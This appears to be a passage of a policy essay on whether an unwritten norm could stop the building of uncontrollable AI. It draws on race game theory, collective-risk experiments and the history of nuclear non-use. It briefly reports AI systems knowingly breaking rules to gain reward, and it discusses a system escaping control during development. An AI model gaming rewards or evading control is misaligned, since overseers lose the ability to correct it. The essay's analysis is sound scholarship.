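Abraham and colleagues leave the question open. In their model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss. Suppose the first to arrive gets 100 and the second 20, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's expected reward by 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 16 and an assurance game if it is above. As in the moratorium model, somebody always builds the technology, so restraint means going slower. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*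 (Root, 2026), added existential risks that accumulate over time and concluded that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### When one breach may end the game

Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, and Goldsmith and Posner argued that some unwritten rules between states work this way. A state that exceeds a fishing limit this year can expect its neighbours to overfish next year. If it cares enough about future catches, it will keep to the limit to avoid that response.

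The threat of retaliation does not deter cheating if a single breach ends the interaction. A state that gains a decisive advantage from its first breach need not fear retaliation, and if the breach destroys both sides, nobody is left to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues modelled this by supposing that AGI might arrive in any round and end the game, and that countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress until then. Cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because countries then have more future income to lose. A norm that relied on the threat of retaliation would therefore weaken as AGI came closer, when it was most needed.

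Retaliation works better if the danger builds up gradually. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI may get ahead of safety, which improves at a steady rate. The further ahead the AI gets, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, firms don't let their AI get ahead of safety, because restraint is in their interest even without a threat of retaliation. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm can deter the other by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat works because a cheater gains only a small lead before its rival can respond.

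Secrecy undermines that threat. If a firm can hide its latest models, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, but they suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh also studied, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), what happens when stopping is irreversible and each firm fears that its rival will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Faster detection of a rival's stopping usually helps, but at some intermediate levels of trust it makes matters worse before it makes them better. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by racing until then. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Better monitoring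 might therefore not help a norm unless the leading developers also had a date or signal for stopping together.

Which of these models fits uncontrollable AI depends on how control would be lost. Rivals might have time to respond to a breach if warning signs came early and got steadily worse, but they would have no time if a system seemed controllable until the day it escaped.

### Disagreement about the danger

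All these thresholds depend on what leaders believe about the risk. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people overstate it. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because organisations, laws and habits had to change first. They argue that a system's power depends on what people connect it to as well as on its capability, and that people rarely give much authority to a system that has not proved itself in less important work. In their view, companies can also limit what a system may access, monitor it and install circuit breakers, so safety does not depend on the system having good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the chance of catastrophe, and they would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI.

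A government that accepted this might put p at 0.1 percent. Abstaining would then make sense only if losing control were at least 999 times as bad as winning is good.

The best reply is that slow adoption offers little protection against a system that escapes during development, since it would not have to wait for hospitals and banks to install it. AI companies have also given their systems considerable authority inside the companies themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that some systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That figure reflects forecasts, and an AI that seeks power would not necessarily be able to defeat human control.

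Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that ordinary businesses are cautious with untested technology. But their argument relies on developers staying cautious, and a race gives them reasons not to. Their essay alone doesn't justify confidence that p is close to zero, nor does a survey alone justify confidence that p is above 9 percent.

Leaders may also disagree about how much they would gain from superintelligence. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that an individual decision-maker might expect it to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. For such a person, G could be as large as L, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

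Such disagreement can make a norm fail even when most states are worried. Suppose one state believes the risks are 10 and 15 percent, as in the left-hand column of the table, and the other believes they are 5 and 8 percent. The second state will build whatever the first does. The first would prefer mutual restraint, but once it realises the second will build, it builds too, because −19.25 is better than −28. The same thing happens if the second state is just as worried but the first does not believe it. Restraint therefore depends on what each state believes about the other's fear, and speeches are poor evidence of that fear, since a state planning to race would also benefit from sounding worried.

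The problem grows with the number of developers. If each of ten developers independently had a one-in-five chance of estimating the risk at below 9 percent, the chance that none of them did would be only 11 percent. With two developers, it would be 64 percent. This effect, known as the "unilateralist's curse", suggests that a norm has better prospects while only a few companies or countries can build the most advanced systems.

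### What models cannot settle

Nobody has measured G, L or p for uncontrollable AI. The models show that an AI race doesn't have to be a prisoner's dilemma, because some values of these variables produce a different game. But we can't use them to determine which game the United States and China are actually playing, and an author can get a prisoner's dilemma or a different game by choosing suitable values.

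Most of the models also treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders have to win elections, which can reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. A company's chief executive may have payoffs different from both the country's and its leaders'. The models described here also leave out deterring a rival by sabotaging its data centres, and assume that both sides know how the risk changes as AI advances.

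Real people also consider more than average payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race. Those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, which their attitudes to risk did not fully explain. This fits the fear of "Subversion" and suggests that convincing everyone of the danger might not be enough.

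The models also take each side's preferences as fixed. They can include a leader's moral aversion to building as a penalty, but they do not explain where that aversion comes from or how it spreads. In an assurance game, whether the two sides abstain or race depends on what each expects the other to do, as well as on the payoffs. Researchers have to study those expectations by observing how people behave.

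## Laboratory experiments on conventions and shared catastrophes

Researchers can observe expectations forming by paying groups of strangers to coordinate when nobody can enforce an agreement. In some experiments, people only have to make the same choice as one another. In others, a group has to share the cost of avoiding a disaster, which is closer to the AI problem because each member would rather the others paid.

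### Conventions without an authority

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online and showed them all the same photograph of a face. In each round, the software paired the players, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each partner earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if not. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices. Nobody told them how many others were playing or asked them to agree as a group.

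When the software could pair anyone with anyone, every group of 24 settled on a single name. Over 60 percent of the players used the leading name by round 12, and all of them did by about round 22. A group of 96 took about as long. But when each player met only the same four neighbours, no name spread to the whole group. Clusters of players settled on different names, and on average a third of the players used the most popular one.

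This supports Schelling's view that people can arrive at a common rule without a referee. The players did so even without an obvious focal point, since each group tried out more names than it had members. Who deals with whom could matter for AI too. If American and Chinese laboratories dealt mainly with others in their own country, they might settle on different ideas of what is off limits. But the players' task was easy in that all the names were equally good and nobody gained by deviating. It was more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than like giving up a weapon.

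In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching game that other researchers had designed for baboons. Extra information made pairs slower to form a convention, much as extra details about the taxpayers spoiled the focal point in Schelling's puzzle. Once pairs had a convention, they kept it even when they could see each other's screens and might have used a simpler method.

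### Overturning a convention

The naming game can also show how many people it takes to change a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people played it in ten groups of 20 to 30. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group, on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the other players adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the additional one.

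Centola and colleagues caution that the 25 percent figure is not universal, because in their model the share depends on how many past rounds people remember when they choose a name. Computer simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (2021) gave a similar range, with no spread below 19 percent and reliable spread above 25 percent. Both results are close to the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink observed. This may be a coincidence, because the experiment paired people at random to name faces, and governments do not interact that way.

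The experiment is better evidence that a tipping point exists than that it lies at any particular number. It also makes change look easy. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) points out that when people face a collective problem, those who move first often lose out, even if everyone has reasons to change. The confederates lost nothing by holding out, whereas a quarter of AI developers who stopped building might lose the race. The experiment also counted a group as a success when 72 percent of its players switched, which would be far too few for a norm that a single developer can defeat.

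### Sharing the cost of avoiding a disaster

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game in which failure hurts everyone. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes the rules. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, players keep whatever they have not paid in. If the fund falls short, they lose it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

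A player who pays an equal share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. So at a 10 percent risk, a group has no financial reason to reach the target. Most groups missed the target, which makes sense at the lowest risk. But about half missed it even at 90 percent, when success through equal shares would have left each player with five times as much, on average, as paying nothing.

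In an assurance game, then, people may fail to reach the better outcome even though nobody would have a reason to leave it once there. Talking helps, but Milinski's players could not talk to each other. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), students at the University of Magdeburg could propose a target for their group and make a nonbinding pledge to contribute before they paid.

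Each group had ten students, who contributed by buying poker chips. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every student received €0.05 for each chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. The group could buy at most 100 cheap chips, so it needed at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss.

When students knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. More than half of the students bought exactly 15 chips, which was the equal share and the focal point. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

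When the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of it. The students had proposed buying an average of 166 chips per group, but they bought an average of 77.

### Why an uncertain threshold undoes cooperation

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and a student's nine partners are buying 135. To reach it, the student has to buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which together cost €6 and pay back €0.75. Buying none would save the student €5.25 but cost €15, so the student is better off buying them.

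Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 160. Each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one twentieth. That reduction is worth a twentieth of €15, or €0.75, to the chip's buyer, who also receives the €0.05 payment. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and returns €0.80, so a self-interested student will not buy it. But the chip is worth €0.80 to each of the ten members, or €8 in total, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

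Cooperation then breaks down. Without expensive chips the group can reach at most 100, and disaster is certain at that level. A self-interested student would then not buy even the cheap chips, which cost €0.10 each and pay back €0.05.

If the range is only 145 to 155, each chip lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, so the expensive chips are again worth buying as long as the others buy theirs. In general, cooperation can be stable if the width of the range is no more than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. Here that limit is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

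In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played the game with five ranges, two narrower than this limit and three wider.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
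| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. This strongly supports the game models, in which a small change in beliefs about risk can turn one game into another. However, the results for the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper, down to the percentage of students who kept their pledges. The two papers probably share those sessions, so they should not count as two independent tests.

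The theory overestimated how selfish people are. It predicted that students facing the three widest ranges would buy nothing, but many bought all their cheap chips. They were willing to make a small sacrifice for the group, though it was too small to prevent the catastrophe.

### Replications and early warnings

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the test with 240 people from an Australian university. They used Milinski's groups of six and ten rounds, added pledges, and took 90 percent of the remaining money from groups that missed the threshold. With a known threshold of $120, groups had on average a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, the chance was 42 percent. Uncertainty again did harm, but less than in the one-shot game.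 Groups facing it paid in about $101 on average, while the prediction for self-interested players was about $11. One possible reason is that players could see after every round whether the others were paying.

Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning that the threshold lay between $108 and $132 raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 61 percent, although with only ten groups the improvement was not statistically significant. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, left the chance at 38 percent. Even after the more precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, which was $2 more per person than an equal share of $120. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted roughly even odds of disaster.

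Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, found that groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold and did worst when they knew neither its value nor the probability of each possible value.

Players can sometimes reduce the uncertainty themselves. In *You Know, So I Know!*, an experiment by Stangenberg and Xu (2025), success rates rose by 12 percentage points when players could acquire private information about the threshold, and by another 11 when their partners could see that they had done so. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, by Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), lists the spread of AI among the problems with this structure. In its model, information helps when it is cheap but does harm when it is expensive. False information also makes groups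 fail more often, especially when it comes from well-connected players.

### The unknown point at which people would lose control of AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control. Suppose that each step up in capability earns a company 1 and that losing control would cost it 100. If the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next 20 steps, the first step carries a 5 percent risk and an expected cost of 5, so the company doesn't take it. If the danger point could be at any of the next 200 steps, the first step has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the company takes it and applies the same reasoning to the next one. The risk per step rises as fewer possible danger points remain, but the company stops only after about 100 steps, and the total risk of disaster over those steps is 50 percent.

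The numbers are invented, but they show how a series of decisions that each look sensible can add up to a reckless one. The company also doesn't count everyone else's losses. If ten parties would each lose 100, the first of the 200 steps adds 5 to their combined expected loss, while the company gains only 1. And if a rival will take the step anyway, stopping may not reduce the danger at all.

This reasoning depends on how large the loss is compared with the gain. The students could lose €15 by being one €1 chip short, whereas a company that lost control of its AI might lose everything. If it valued that loss at 1,000 instead of 100, it would stop before the first of the 200 steps. An uncertain threshold therefore prevents restraint among people who think the harm would be merely bad, or who doubt that there is a threshold, but not necessarily among those who think the harm would be extreme.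 The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation offers little reassurance here, because every student knew that failure would cost at least €10.

Better tests of AI systems could narrow the range, but the Australian results suggest that a warning would have to be quite precise, and precise warnings may come only when the danger is close. Barrett and Dannenberg propose adding penalties that people control. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so it was in each country's interest to join if the others did.

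An unwritten norm could do something similar by setting a line well short of where the danger might begin. Everyone would know where that line was, even without knowing the real threshold. But crossing it would usually cause no disaster, so only other people's reactions would deter a company. Rivals might also be tempted to put the line at their best guess of the danger point, as the Australian groups did, and leave no margin for error.

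### From students to governments

The participants in the catastrophe games were mostly students and had at most a few dozen euros or dollars at stake. Nobody knows whether heads of government would be more careful with millions of lives or more willing to gamble because a rival frightened them. Governments can also negotiate for years and punish one another, which might make them more successful than strangers with one chance to pledge.

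The main experiments gave everyone the same money and the same choices, whereas some countries and companies are far ahead in AI. When the 2018 study gave players between €20 and €60 each, effort became unfairly distributed, according to its title. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment in which the software made poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while rich players paid nothing. The rich kept paying much less after that, but pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of avoiding catastrophe, because the rich could signal that they would make up for paying less. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), communication helped even culturally mixed groups, but it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. Free riders would matter more with AI than in these games, where one player's extra contributions can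 cover another's shortfall.

The players were not states either. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 people into six "countries" of three, but these groups had no armies, elections or secret research programmes. Language models are no better substitutes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play Milinski's game, and four paid roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five paid even when there was no risk and paying could only cost them money. Human groups are more likely to reach the target when the risk is high, so the models' cooperation is poor evidence of how people would behave.

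Most of these experiments also recorded what players did but not whether they thought it wrong to fall short. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (2024) describes two exceptions, 28-day experiments in Spain that measured both what players did and what they believed people ought to do.

The lack of secrecy is probably the most misleadingly hopeful feature of the catastrophe games. In the repeated games, players saw every contribution after each round, so nobody could pretend to have paid. An AI company, however, could announce that it had stopped and continue in private. Even with a known threshold and no way to hide what they had done, two of Barrett and Dannenberg's ten groups failed because one person in each broke a promise.

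## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

Since 1945, governments have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons when the outcome of a war might depend on it, a far higher stake than the few euros students risk in laboratory experiments. So far they have always decided against it. Historians have tried to find out why, partly by studying what leaders said in private.

### How historians look for a norm

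Tannenwald read minutes of secret meetings, official memos and memoirs, and she interviewed policymakers. If American leaders had refrained from using nuclear weapons for material reasons alone, she reasoned, they would have discussed only things like the number of bombs, the available targets and the risk of a wider war. If a norm had also restrained them, some would have mentioned it. They might have warned that voters or allies would object, or said that using the bomb was simply wrong.

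Such remarks may be insincere when they come from speeches, or from memoirs, whose writers like to present their restraint as principled. They are more credible in minutes that officials expected to stay secret. They are most credible when the officials wanted to be free to use the bomb and complained that a taboo prevented them, because they had no reason to invent one.

### Japan and Korea

In 1945 there was no taboo against using nuclear weapons. Most officials who knew of the bomb assumed that the United States would use it as soon as it was ready, at first against Germany and, after Germany surrendered, against Japan. American bombers had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in one night by firebombing Tokyo, so an atomic attack seemed to continue the existing bombing campaign. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of using the bomb.

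The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. As Tannenwald recounts, Truman later refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. He put the weapons under a new civilian commission, and only the president could order their use.

The Korean War tested this reluctance. In November 1950 Chinese troops entered the war and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb the year before but could do little harm to the United States. America's top military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless advised against using atomic weapons. They thought the country had too few bombs to spare any from the defence of Europe, that Korea offered few good targets, and that an indecisive attack would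 make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

These reasons are all military, but other officials had different ones. A State Department officer warned that atomic bombing would outrage the world even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that the US was considering using the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington to discuss it.

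The military reasons for not using the bomb are also weaker than they seem. According to Tannenwald, officers who favoured using it tended to find good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. A research group reported in 1951 that there were many large targets but that American forces had not trained to hit them. Tannenwald suspects that Truman's dislike of the bomb had delayed the training, which is possible but hard to test.

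The minutes from 1953 are better evidence. President Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring, when the United States was no longer short of bombs. Eisenhower called nuclear weapons "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and agreed with Secretary of State Dulles that they had to destroy the "tabu" around them. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", a remark that stayed classified until 1996. The record of that remark is probably the best single document in favour of a norm. But Dulles was worried about a public opinion he did not share, so the remark is evidence of concern for reputation more than of conscience.

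In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks broke down. A few weeks later China accepted terms for a truce, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried it out.

### The attempt to make the bomb ordinary

After the war, the Eisenhower administration set out to remove the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them "as available for use as other munitions". The following year NATO agreed to plan for using small nuclear weapons first if Soviet conventional forces attacked. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands near the Chinese coast, Eisenhower told the press he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

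In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) doubts that Eisenhower had really decided to do so. He thinks Dulles may have seen the defence of Quemoy, one of those islands, as a superb opportunity to break the taboo, though China never gave him the chance. The opportunity would have been superb because American forces could have fired only at attacking troops, at sea or on beaches with no civilians nearby.

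Meanwhile, public opposition to nuclear weapons was growing. Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed a 1950 petition to ban the bomb. A communist-led organisation had started the petition, and the Soviet Union had an obvious motive for supporting it, since its larger conventional forces made it less dependent on nuclear weapons. But fear was also spreading among people with no sympathy for Moscow. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, scientists, churches and housewives protested against radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk. By the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did.

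The United Nations gave opponents of nuclear weapons a permanent place to press their case. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a new category, which grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones and separated them from "conventional" weapons. From 1961, the growing number of countries allied with neither superpower passed resolutions calling for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, which the United States voted against.

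American officials tried to resist this pressure by withholding information about radiation and keeping peace groups under surveillance, but they failed. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's nuclear policy. He was adapting to the norm, though he had not come to share it.

### Vietnam and the Gulf

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had little to do with the decision not to use them. American leaders did fear that China would send troops and that the United States might then need nuclear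 weapons to defeat it, although the Joint Chiefs thought this risk was lower.

Documents from the time suggest that many officials did not consider the nuclear option at all. In 1967 a White House memo listed seven ways to speed up progress in the Vietnam War. The last, which the author called "virtually unthinkable", was to use small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, later described presenting unusual designs to State Department planners in 1965. In one, a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer no nuclear effects. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all. A taboo on any nuclear explosion in war can explain this, as can a wish to keep a simple line between nuclear and conventional weapons, but fear of killing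 civilians cannot.

Tannenwald concludes that President Nixon probably saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons and held back because other people thought it was wrong. In 1969 his staff prepared a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, which may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. He cancelled it after huge protests that October. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons on any specific occasion, but Nixon said that he had considered it.

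The Gulf War of 1991 is weaker evidence, because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the stigma was one reason the United States had developed such good alternatives. President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, though officials hinted in public that he might. American commanders did destroy much of Iraq's electricity and water supply, which indirectly killed large numbers of civilians, and Tannenwald argues that the attention to nuclear weapons made people less likely to object to that kind of destruction. Similarly, a norm against superintelligence might make people too relaxed about dangerous AI that fell just short of it.

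### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

People who credit deterrence argue that nuclear-armed states have not used nuclear weapons against one another because they feared retaliation, and have not used them against anyone else because they had no military need to or feared a wider war. This explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when both were vulnerable, but it explains poorly why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, a nuclear power, is also puzzling on this account, unless the Argentine government was confident that Britain would not use the bomb.

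In *Taboo or tradition?*, T. V. Paul (2010) attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons partly to a tradition. Leaders held back because they understood how horrific a nuclear attack would be and expected it to ruin their country's reputation, and their repeated restraint became a tradition. Paul considers the word "taboo" far-fetched, because a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear-armed states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. A tradition can change under enough pressure, and Paul worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all widened the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, also counts against a strict taboo, because it found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans.

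Schelling uses the words taboo, convention and tradition almost interchangeably, but his explanation is closest to Paul's. He admires President Johnson's 1964 remark that no nation had used the atom against another "for 19 peril-filled years", and interprets those years as an investment that a single attack would have wasted. He also points out that the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs there. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Soviet leaders therefore seem to have expected mutual restraint even while denying it was possible, which is good evidence of tacit coordination but weak evidence about their morals.

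Tannenwald considers the taboo a necessary part of the explanation, though not all of it, because leaders spoke of nuclear use as wrong as well as imprudent. She answers the point about war plans by saying that prohibitions develop gradually, ruling out one use after another until only use as a last resort remains.

Paul's explanation, that leaders feared for their country's reputation, fits Eisenhower and Nixon, while Tannenwald's, that they thought using nuclear weapons was wrong, better fits several of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers. Fear of retaliation probably mattered most between the superpowers. Paul's and Tannenwald's explanations overlap, because a nuclear attack would damage a country's reputation only if enough other people thought it was wrong. The difference between them matters most for how long the restraint will last. A leader who holds back only for fear of disapproval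 will stop holding back once the stakes are high enough, and so will the head of an AI company with the same motive.

### Counting only the crises that ended well

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. He was wrong, but the danger may still have been large. If leaders went through ten crises, each with a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, they would avoid it in all ten about 35 percent of the time. If even one crisis since 1945 had led to nuclear use, people might now cite this history as proof that unwritten norms don't work.

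This problem, called survivorship bias, makes the long record of non-use weaker evidence than it seems. The minutes are less exposed to it, because Dulles complained about the taboo before anyone knew how the Korean War would end. They are good evidence that an inhibition existed, but they cannot show that it would have held in a worse crisis. In the summer of 1950, for example, American and South Korean troops were trapped around the port of Pusan, and it seemed they might not be able to hold out or escape. The landing at Inchon rescued them, so Truman never had to choose between using the bomb and losing an army.

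Tannenwald accepts that chance played a part. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she writes, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Her detailed evidence comes from the United States, a democracy whose leaders had to care about public opinion, and there is much less evidence from Moscow, Beijing and Islamabad.

### Whether the norm could survive a first use

Schelling says we do not know whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, or Nixon in Vietnam. Another attack like Hiroshima might have made people loathe the bomb even more. But if a few small bombs had ended a war quickly and killed mostly soldiers, people might have come to see them as useful, and Israel might have used one against Egyptian forces in 1973.

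Tannenwald thinks that whether the nuclear taboo survived a violation would depend on who broke it and how others reacted. If terrorists broke it, governments could treat the attack as an outrage and tighten the rules. A deliberate attack by a major power would be much harder to contain, especially if it worked. She sees strong reasons for the victim and its allies not to reply with nuclear weapons, since that would make using them seem acceptable. Still, she considers this taboo more fragile than the one on incest, which survives many violations because most stay hidden and a large society continues to condemn them. A nuclear attack would be very public, and there are few states to uphold the norm afterwards.

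Russia has strained the norm since invading Ukraine in 2022. Its leaders have repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 President Putin approved a looser official doctrine. It allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that poses a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the 2020 version required a threat to the state's existence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Tannenwald thinks such agreements help support the taboo because they create more settings in which a government would have to justify a nuclear attack.

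Yet Russia has fought a long war, with heavy losses, against a country without nuclear weapons and has not used its own. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit long-range bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. India and Pakistan also fought for four days in May 2025 without using nuclear weapons. Other governments have condemned even the threats. In November 2022, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

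All three explanations fit Russia's restraint. Putin may have feared a Western military response or the loss of Chinese and Indian support, or he may have expected a strike to achieve little on the battlefield. Historians can't compare these motives until they can read the Russian minutes. For now, leaders seem to follow the norm more closely in their actions than in their statements.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

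In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works by researchers who looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most concern early attempts at control, strategy between rival powers, international institutions or safety regulation. Norms appear mainly as a fallback for cases where governments cannot verify an agreement. The differences from nuclear weapons these researchers mention most include that AI is software, that it develops quickly, that private companies lead its development, and that there is no consensus on its danger like the one after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is reasonable, and nuclear history offers several such lessons for an unwritten norm.

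Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but the horror did not produce a norm by itself. Most Americans approved of the bombing, and the mass protests began only after fallout from tests reached people's food. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that harm well short of a catastrophe can mobilise people, particularly if it affects them personally. However, the protesters could point to two ruined cities as proof of where the danger led, and there is no comparable proof for uncontrollable AI.

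The bomb also already existed, and states could keep it as a deterrent while resolving not to use it, which made restraint much easier. A company that refrains from building a powerful AI system gets no such benefit. A closer nuclear parallel is the attempt to prevent the bomb from being built or to place it under international control, which went badly. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. According to Hatz's summary of a study by Grace, he had limited or ambiguous success at best. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. A leading AI country that called for everyone to stop would probably meet the same suspicion.

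For four years only the United States had the bomb, and it spread slowly to other countries after that. Tannenwald believes this gave the taboo against using it time to develop. By contrast, several companies in at least two countries already build leading AI systems. The use of a nuclear weapon is also unmistakable, whereas a company could build an uncontrollable AI system without outsiders noticing.

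The table compares nuclear non-use with the six conditions that theories of norms suggest.

| Condition | Nuclear non-use | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Yes, though people had to defend it against smaller bombs | No equally sharp line yet |
| Visible breaches | Yes | Perhaps not until too late |
| Shared belief in the harm | Weak in 1945, strong by the 1960s | Disputed, with no Hiroshima to settle it |
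| A small gain from cheating | Often, since the United States could afford to lose in Vietnam | Possibly a decisive advantage |
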